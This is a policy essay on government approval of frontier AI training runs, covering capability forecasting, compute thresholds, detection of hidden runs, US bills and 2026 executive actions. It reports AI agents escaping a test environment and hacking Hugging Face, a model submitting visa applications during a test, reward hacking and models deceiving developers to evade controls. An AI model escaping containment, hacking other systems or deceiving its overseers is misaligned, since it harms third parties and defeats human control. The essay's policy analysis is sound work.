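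These were ordinary language tests on fairly small models, and forecasts do better under steadier conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple curve when researchers hold their methods constant, but that models trained with similar amounts of computation differ widely after post-training. A frontier lab changes its post-training with nearly every model.

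The best evidence that regulators could forecast a model's abilities comes from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), whose method predicted when abilities would appear in individual runs of small models and passed three blind trials. The paper also gives reasons the method may not work for frontier models. It needs an early sign that an ability is coming, and nobody has found one for most of the abilities that worry regulators. A frontier lab also trains each large model only once, so it has no similar runs to check a forecast against.

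Once a run has started, the evidence improves somewhat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a method that uses measurements taken during training to predict reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. Given one run that will lead to reward hacking and one that will not, the method correctly identifies which is which 82 per cent of the time. This is accurate enough to help decide which runs to examine closely, but not to be the sole reason for stopping a run that costs a billion dollars.

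### What a wrong decision looks like

Any review built on such evidence will make mistakes, and their number depends heavily on how rare dangerous runs are. In an invented example, 2 per cent of proposed runs would produce a dangerous model. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of those and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 applications:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
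| Safe runs | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All runs | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged runs, or 14 per cent, are dangerous. If the regulator refused every flagged application, six refusals out of seven would stop a safe model.

That could still be the right policy. The regulator blocks about six safe runs for each dangerous one, so refusal is justified if a dangerous run does more than about six times as much harm as losing a safe one. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would easily exceed that threshold, but one that made online fraud a little easier might not. The regulator therefore can't decide from a flag alone and also has to say what kind of harm it fears.

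Nobody knows the true share of dangerous runs. If it were 20 per cent, then with the same reviewers and tests, two-thirds of the flagged runs would be dangerous. The regulator could not learn the share quickly, because if it were 2 per cent, 20 applications a year would include only one dangerous run every two and a half years on average.

Staged approval makes better use of weak evidence. The regulator lets the 114 flagged runs start under strict security and tests each one early, instead of refusing them all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the first review. It would flag about 14 dangerous runs and 5 safe ones, so roughly three-quarters of the runs it stopped would be dangerous. Nearly all the safe runs would only be delayed. If the testers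 also examined the 886 cleared runs, they would probably catch three or four of the four dangerous ones that the reviewers had missed, but they would also wrongly flag 44 more safe runs.

The benefit of staged approval depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both used the same test, a model that wrongly passed one would probably pass the other. Staging also allows some dangerous models to exist for a while, partly trained, on the lab's machines. It therefore suits a regulator that trusts the lab's security more than forecasts about the model. If security is weak, refusing approval before training starts is safer.

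### How efficiency erodes a threshold

All of this applies only to runs that need permission in the first place. Labs keep finding better methods and better data, so the computation needed for a given ability falls each year. Assume that efficiency triples annually. Two years after the run in the example, another developer could reach the same ability with

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is a third of the threshold. That developer would not have to apply.

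A tripling is close to what older studies found, and the current rate may be much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. The effect on the example varies accordingly:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation needed after two years | Time until the ability falls below 10²⁶ FLOP |
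|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 19 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 12 months |
| 10 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 months |
| 50 times | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3 months |

By Epoch AI's best guess, the cost of matching the example run would fall from $360 million–$1.7 billion to $4 million–$17 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

The evidence behind these rates is poor. Published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, because companies rarely disclose their training computation and benchmarks go out of date quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, gives an estimate near the upper end. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of that result.

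The rate may also be lower for small developers than for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help larger runs more. If that pattern has continued, someone training well below the threshold benefits less than the headline rate implies. But the paper's experiments used tiny models, and Epoch AI thinks that much of the recent progress came from better data, which small developers can use too.

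A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, but it would then have to review many more developers. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, the regulator would have to cut the threshold a hundredfold in two years to keep covering that ability. It could also raise the threshold as the frontier advances and accept that older abilities spread. That is reasonable if the main danger comes from whatever is newest and least understood, but a poor choice if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, which is just as harmful two years later.

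### What a count of one run leaves out

A threshold for a single run also assumes that the run produces most of a model's ability. This was nearly true when legislators first proposed thresholds, but it is less true now.

Training computation is an imperfect guide to a model's capability, partly because of reinforcement learning after the main run, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model trained this way, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later, GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

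A developer can also copy a stronger model by training a weaker one on its outputs, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to imitate. But a regulator who approves one large run may indirectly be approving many small ones that no one will review.

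A model can gain ability without further training if it uses more computation when it runs, either by thinking for longer or by attempting a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustration in which an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. It found that every existing threshold regime counts only training computation. This gap in coverage is smaller if the extra thinking takes a lot of computation, since Barnett notes that only large clusters could then supply it, and a regulator would already be watching those.

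Finally, a developer can divide the work into many small runs. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Dozens of small models working together may also do what one large model does. A law could add up related runs, but it would have to define which runs are related. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, a failed run that the lab restarted from a saved version, or an earlier model that helped to design the new one. A legislature can answer these questions, but it would have to revise the answers often, and labs would have a reason to arrange their work around them.

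### Companies or abilities as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. They compare this with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in one part of a firm can make the rest unsafe. A covered lab might have to report periodically on new abilities in any of its models, and before any major decision likely to bring a large gain in abilities. The rules could also cover its experiments, its internal use of models, its protection of research secrets and its vetting of staff. The final training runs behind released models use only a small part of a lab's research computing, so rules limited to those runs would miss most of it.

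A lab might try to stay under the spending threshold by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be obvious in such a small industry, and banking law already has tests for companies under common control. They are more worried about dangerous models from developers behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. The efficiency figures show how soon that could matter, since a developer that can reach last year's frontier for a few tens of millions of dollars spends far too little to trigger a billion-dollar rule. A law on training approval would also have to specify which of a covered company's many runs need permission.

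Legislators could instead require a licence for models with specified dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen. That would target the harm directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would reward labs for not testing their models, because a company that never tests for an ability never learns that it needs a licence. The rule could work if government testers examined the current model themselves and used the results to decide whether the next training run needs a licence, though the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview shows how much they might miss.

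Of the three triggers, spending is a good way to decide which companies must report. Regulators can use computation to decide which of those companies' runs need an application, provided someone updates the threshold. Measured ability is better for setting the conditions and deciding whether a run may continue.

### Finding a run that nobody reported

A lab that expects a refusal may be tempted not to apply. The regulator's best defence is that frontier training needs many specialised chips, and few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one firm makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three make the necessary memory, and one makes the most advanced manufacturing machines. Officials can therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. For chips already sold, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation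 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes combining compulsory reporting of large clusters with several years of sales records from makers and distributors.

Such records already cover most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and nearly 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners.

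Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Whether that is good enough depends on the threshold. At 35 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 such chips perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the example run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take them 2.7 years, which is too slow to be worth hiding. Two years later, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 110 days if training efficiency triples each year, or in ten days if it rises tenfold each year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude more generally that, as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden sites fails before the other controls do. They compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements, four of which include approval before training, and found that the proposals concentrate on supervising declared sites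 and pay less attention to finding undeclared ones.

Within one country, an undeclared training run is more likely to take place in a known data centre than in a secret one. Cloud companies' records and physical measurements can help reveal it. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), an outside electricity meter detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Employees could also report an undeclared run, since a frontier run involves many of them. Barnett recommends legal protection for those who do, along with staff interviews and perhaps inspectors who work permanently at the labs, as they do at American nuclear plants.

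### The staff and access a regulator would need

The regulator would need people who understand machine learning, computer security and chips, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's plan for compulsory testing before release. It considers what CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would need for that narrower job. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year, less than a third of the lowest cost estimate for the single training run in the example. Khan expects the computing to be affordable, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Expert staff are scarce, and the labs can pay them much more. Secure computers for tests that involve classified knowledge of weapons are also scarce. Other agencies hold that knowledge, and CAISI's staff would need clearances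 to receive it.

Staff hired from the labs may go back to them, so Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs. She also questions OpenAI's preference for private assessors certified by the government. Private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, but with only about five frontier labs, the government could do the work itself. Labs would then not be choosing and paying their own examiners.

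To judge an application, officials would need access to the lab's internal test results, including the bad ones, and the data behind its forecasts. During the run they would need the intermediate versions of the model, the training records and the right to question engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about the models that companies use only internally. These are the models a reviewer would most want to compare with the proposed one.

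Even a well-staffed regulator will sometimes run out of time. OpenAI's plan would let a company release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, so the check would be weakest when the testers were busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. For a training run, an extension would delay the run by some weeks, while the lab may already be paying for the chips.

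## Should the check come before training or before release?

A regulator that waits until a company wants to release a model can test the model itself instead of relying on a forecast. Testers could count Mythos Preview's working attacks on Firefox directly, whereas a forecast based on Opus 4.6 would have been far too low.

Reviewers with better evidence make fewer mistakes. In the earlier invented case of 1,000 proposed runs, 20 of which would produce a dangerous model, reviewers who saw only the plans caught 16 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 98 safe runs. Suppose reviewers who could test the finished models would catch 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the safe ones. They would block 19 dangerous models and about 20 safe ones, so about half of their refusals would be right, compared with one in seven before training.

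A refusal after training is more expensive, because the developer has already paid for the run. Let C be the cost of training a model and V what a safe model earns. A mistaken refusal before training costs the developer V − C, since it keeps the money it would have spent. A mistaken refusal after training costs the full V. The later check also wastes the cost of training the 19 dangerous models it blocks. Even so, developers as a group lose less from the later check as long as

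20V + 19C < 98(V − C), or V > 1.5C

The final training run is a small part of a lab's research spending, so a lab could hardly stay in business unless its models earned far more than one and a half times their training cost. Customers would also lose fewer useful models.

Before release, only the company's staff and a few testers can use a model, so a novice who wants help with a biological weapon has to wait for the release or steal the model. If the main danger is misuse by strangers, a check before release is early enough, and researchers can keep working during it.

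### What can go wrong before release

A check before release would not prevent someone from stealing the model earlier, or the company from using it for its own research, which may turn out to be the most important use. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. If he is right, a lab could use a model to build several generations of successors before releasing it.

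A model can also get out by itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported the break-in, and OpenAI published its own account five days later.

A release rule would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not releasing them. The incident shows that an AI system can harm another company before its developer asks to release it. Approval before training could have prevented the break-in only if the regulator had refused the run or set a condition on how the lab isolates its tests. Setting a condition is more realistic, because an inspector can examine a test environment without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

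The incident also shows a risk in release approval. To approve a release, someone has to test the finished model for dangerous abilities, including hacking. A law that requires more of these tests creates more chances for a model to escape, unless it also sets standards for the places where the tests happen.

Members of Congress reacted quickly, and most wanted powers over models inside the companies. A House "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add containment rules to a bill already before the House, according to an August report (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports,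 Common Cause and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally", and for mandatory independent audits.

How much harm would have to happen before release to justify an early check with worse evidence? The invented figures give a rough answer. Let h be the share of the expected harm from dangerous models that comes before release. Reviewers who see only the plans prevent 80 per cent of all the harm, because a model that nobody trains can do none. Reviewers at release prevent 95 per cent of the later harm and none of the earlier harm. They do better only if

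0.95 × (1 − h) > 0.80, or h < 0.16

With these figures, the early check prevents more harm if more than about a sixth of the harm comes before release, even though its tests are much worse. Someone who mainly fears that novices will misuse a public model would put h close to zero. Someone who fears theft by a rival state, or AI research that nobody can supervise, might put it above half. Nobody has measured h, and much of the disagreement about timing comes from different guesses about it.

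### Where the American bills act

The main federal bills, apart from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, let a company start a training run without government approval. They differ in what the government can do afterwards.

The oldest of them, S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, came from the Republican Mitt Romney and four other senators. It would have created a review office in the Commerce Department with $50 million. Before deploying a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a company would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results. The office would have had 90 days to review them, and could have banned the model if the company had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The bill did not allow the office to require tests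 for any other risk, so it could not have made a company test whether its model tended to evade human control.

S. 5616 gave the office a veto but did not make companies wait for its consent. The bill prohibited the deployment of a model that the office had banned, but not one still under review. A company could have submitted its results and released the model the next day, unless the Commerce Department had prohibited this by regulation. After a ban, a company could have asked for a second review and appealed to the Commerce Secretary, with 90 days for each. Together with the first review, that comes to about nine months, which is longer than the usual gap between the leading American labs.

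The bill would also have required developers to follow federal standards during training for protecting model weights and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would similarly have required developers to put a safety and security protocol in place before training began, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Neither bill would have given anyone the power to approve training runs.

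Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, asked for less in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill covers developers once they take steps to start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and lets the Energy Department demand their code, training data and weights. A company that refuses may not deploy its model and must pay at least $1 million a day. The bill gives the department no power to reject a model, however, so a company that complies may deploy whatever the tests find.

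The sponsors intended this as a first step. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, possibly with licences. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes this requirement as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. In the meantime, officials would have very little power to act on what they learned about each model during training, though they would learn a good deal.

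Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true release licence. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify its work, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Unless it treats an agency's silence as approval, a slow agency would hold back every new model. Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. In September he had seemed more interested in what happens inside the labs, calling truly independent monitors within the companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

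The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has been working with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on another bill that would put the check at release. It would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

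The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies on an emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a loss of control is a reportable incident in its own right. So is a case where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The government would therefore hear about an escape like the one in July, but could suspend the model only if it also found an imminent risk of catastrophe.

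This power can apply earlier than a release licence, because an order could halt a training run. It is also harder to use, because the government must find and prove the danger. The model stays in use until it does. OpenAI endorsed the bill's independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three leading bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It is still a discussion draft, by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. All three bills let states keep stronger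 laws.

Anthropic has also written a draft bill, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to issue the order.

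In the table, a dash marks a detail that press accounts of the bill leave out.

| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | If the agency is late | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Deployment outside the company of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Commerce's review office | The bill sets no consequence and does not make the company wait | Second review; appeal to the Commerce Secretary | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly deploying a banned model |
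| S. 2938 (2025) | Start of a run above 10²⁶ FLOP, for the duty to take part; deployment, for the ban on companies that do not | Nobody approves the model; the Energy Department tests it and reports | No deadline for the tests | None in the bill | At least $1 million a day |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Release of an advanced model | A new regulator in Commerce | — | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | The Commerce Secretary | The model stays in use | Hearing and court review | Up to $10 million per violation per day |
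| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Internal or external deployment | The Commerce Secretary, after tests by government evaluators | — | — | Civil penalties, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the stated harms | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The model stays in use until the court acts | The case begins in court | — |

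The column on what happens if the agency is late distinguishes the bills better than their sponsors' descriptions do. The developer bears the consequences of a delay under a licence, while the public is left exposed under an emergency power. The text of S. 5616 puts the consequences on the public, although the bill sounds like a licence.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Safety advocates attacked the draft as soon as it appeared, and Hashim argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. The draft would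 also bar the states and any other agency or official from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

Critics also objected to the rules for evaluators. A lab could choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. FRONTIER would license evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. With many state laws overridden, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim considers this indefensible for a company whose co-founder expects such rapid progress.

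The draft's requirement of imminent harm may be a bigger weakness than any of these. Before release, no outsider has the model, so a regulator could rarely show that a disaster is about to happen. The best time to act is while the danger is still uncertain, and the draft rules that out. The July incident would probably not have met the test. Nobody had identified an imminent risk before the agents escaped, and the break-in probably did far less than $1 billion in damage.

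Anthropic had a reason to want a court involved, because an official who can block a model for being unsafe can also block it because the company has annoyed the president. The government had already restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, and Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch." But a court can guard against abuse without hearing the case first. FRONTIER lets the Secretary act at once, under a short time limit, and then gives the company a hearing and court review. A mistaken order under that system would cost a lab several weeks of sales, while a mistaken delay under Anthropic's system could leave a dangerous model in use for as long as the case lasted.

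The company conceded some points within days. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, and he suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on company security and says it has ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research that FRONTIER lacked. In November Dario Amodei went well beyond the draft, proposing that the government be able to block both training and internal use.

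### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these bills treat publishing a model's weights as one form of release. S. 5616 and S. 2938 both explicitly include open-source release in deployment. This keeps the legal category simple, but mistakenly publishing weights has very different consequences from other mistaken releases.

A company that offers a model as an online service can watch for misuse, close accounts or repair a safeguard. A regulator that wrongly approved the service can still order the company to stop. Once the company has published the weights, an order binds only the company, and everyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further.

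The emergency powers in FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft are therefore nearly useless once a model's weights are published, because they depend on the government noticing a danger and then having something to switch off. The government has to decide before release or give up most of its control. That is a good argument for requiring approval to publish the weights of the most capable models, even in a country that prefers lighter rules for online services.

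Reviewers would also need to set a harder test for open weights than for an online service. They can test an online service with the safeguards the company will run, but for open weights they have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, give the model better tools and combine it with methods that do not exist yet. A model could therefore be safe enough to offer online but not to publish. With separate approvals, the company could still sell access to a model whose weights it had to keep private.

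Publishing a model also multiplies the number of people the law covers. Under S. 5616, anyone who fine-tunes a covered model is a developer, with the same security and red-teaming duties as the lab that built it. If a lab published a model above the threshold and it became as popular as Llama 2, thousands of researchers and small firms would take on duties that only a large company could meet. A sensible law would exempt modifications that add no significant ability.

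Foreign developers are harder to deal with. S. 5616 covers any large model that users in the United States can reach, wherever its developer is. An American office could ban a foreign lab from publishing a model but would have trouble enforcing the ban, and Americans could download the model from a server abroad. A single country's release licence therefore works worst for open weights. Approval before training would work no better, since the foreign lab would not have to apply for that either.

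### Approving internal use

A regulator could also check a model after training but before the company starts using it in its own work. The model would be finished, so testing it would provide nearly as good evidence as testing at release. The company would not yet have set thousands of copies to work on research or given them access to its own systems.

Among the current bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this. Its evaluators would already be inside the company, so they could begin testing partly trained versions instead of waiting for training to end. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would presumably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Rep. Sara Jacobs complains in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For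 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

The draft also contains a power that could affect training itself. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, most obviously computing power. If CAISI limited the computation in a single run, a lab that wanted to exceed the limit would have to ask for a new one, which would amount to seeking approval for the run. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

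They consider delay the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall about thirtyfold over those 18 months.

Any law of this kind also has to define when internal use begins, which is not obvious. Engineers use a model as soon as they test it, and labs learn from partly trained versions long before a run ends. If testing counted as use, evaluators would have to approve a model before they could examine it. If testing did not count, the rule would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A legislature could instead require approval before a company connects a model to the internet, runs more than a certain number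 of copies, or lets it help train a successor, and could set separate containment standards for tests.

Companies would dislike a check before internal use more than one before training, because Lifland estimates that a wait before internal use slows progress far more. An authority that cared only about containment would therefore try to keep the wait short.

Neither this check nor a release licence protects the weights while the lab is training the model. S. 5616 proposed to protect them with cybersecurity standards and fines of up to $1 million a day. Over a 100-day run the fines could reach $100 million, a fraction of what a frontier run costs, and a lab in a close race might prefer to pay them. Training approval would remove that option, because the lab could not start until an inspector had reviewed its security. A review that covered only security would also avoid the strongest objection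 to approval before training, because the inspector would not need to forecast what the model could do.

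## How do governments control frontier models today?

The United States, China and the European Union can each keep a frontier model from the public, but none of them requires a lab to ask permission before training one. American officials held models back in 2026 with one sudden order and at least one private request. Chinese officials test a service before it opens to the public. The EU may learn of a model before its training starts, but the company can begin training without waiting for a reply.

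### The American events of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was far better than its predecessor at attacking the Firefox browser, and let only a handful of organisations use it. Horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned the heads of major AI companies about model security before the release. By early May, fifteen months after Trump set out to free AI from government constraints, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

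On 2 June, the US president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether a model still under development would count, and could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners" the developer had helped choose. Those partners would get the model early, so officials could see it well before the public did.

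Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the order gave no role to CAISI, the government's existing testing centre. CAISI had recently announced new agreements to test models, but an unnamed source told Axios that the centre had orders to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its own plan.

Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in section 3 can be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers developing models as well as releasing them, so section 3 does not authorize mandatory approval of training runs. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3. Another clause preserves any powers agencies have under other laws, and companies cannot enforce any part of the order in court.

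Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other laws. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or getting help with sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a particular firm needs an export licence. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

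Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Press reports attributed the letter to a warning from an American company, which had told senior officials that researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards and use the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models had them too. It is doubtful that export-control law supports such an order, and a customer with staff in Canada soon sued to overturn it.

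The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nearly three weeks after losing it.

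On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for the limited launch after OpenAI showed them the models. Altman called this "bad news" and made clear that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements.

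In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and decided not to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask about it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have a deadline, how they choose the trusted partners, or what a company can do if it disagrees with the officials.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that it had no legal force and named no auditors.

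A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force due to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility for them. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among its members. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; and Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal personnel office in 2025.

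The task force took its first action before it had formally met. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The four leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

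At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which started the 120 days that end in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

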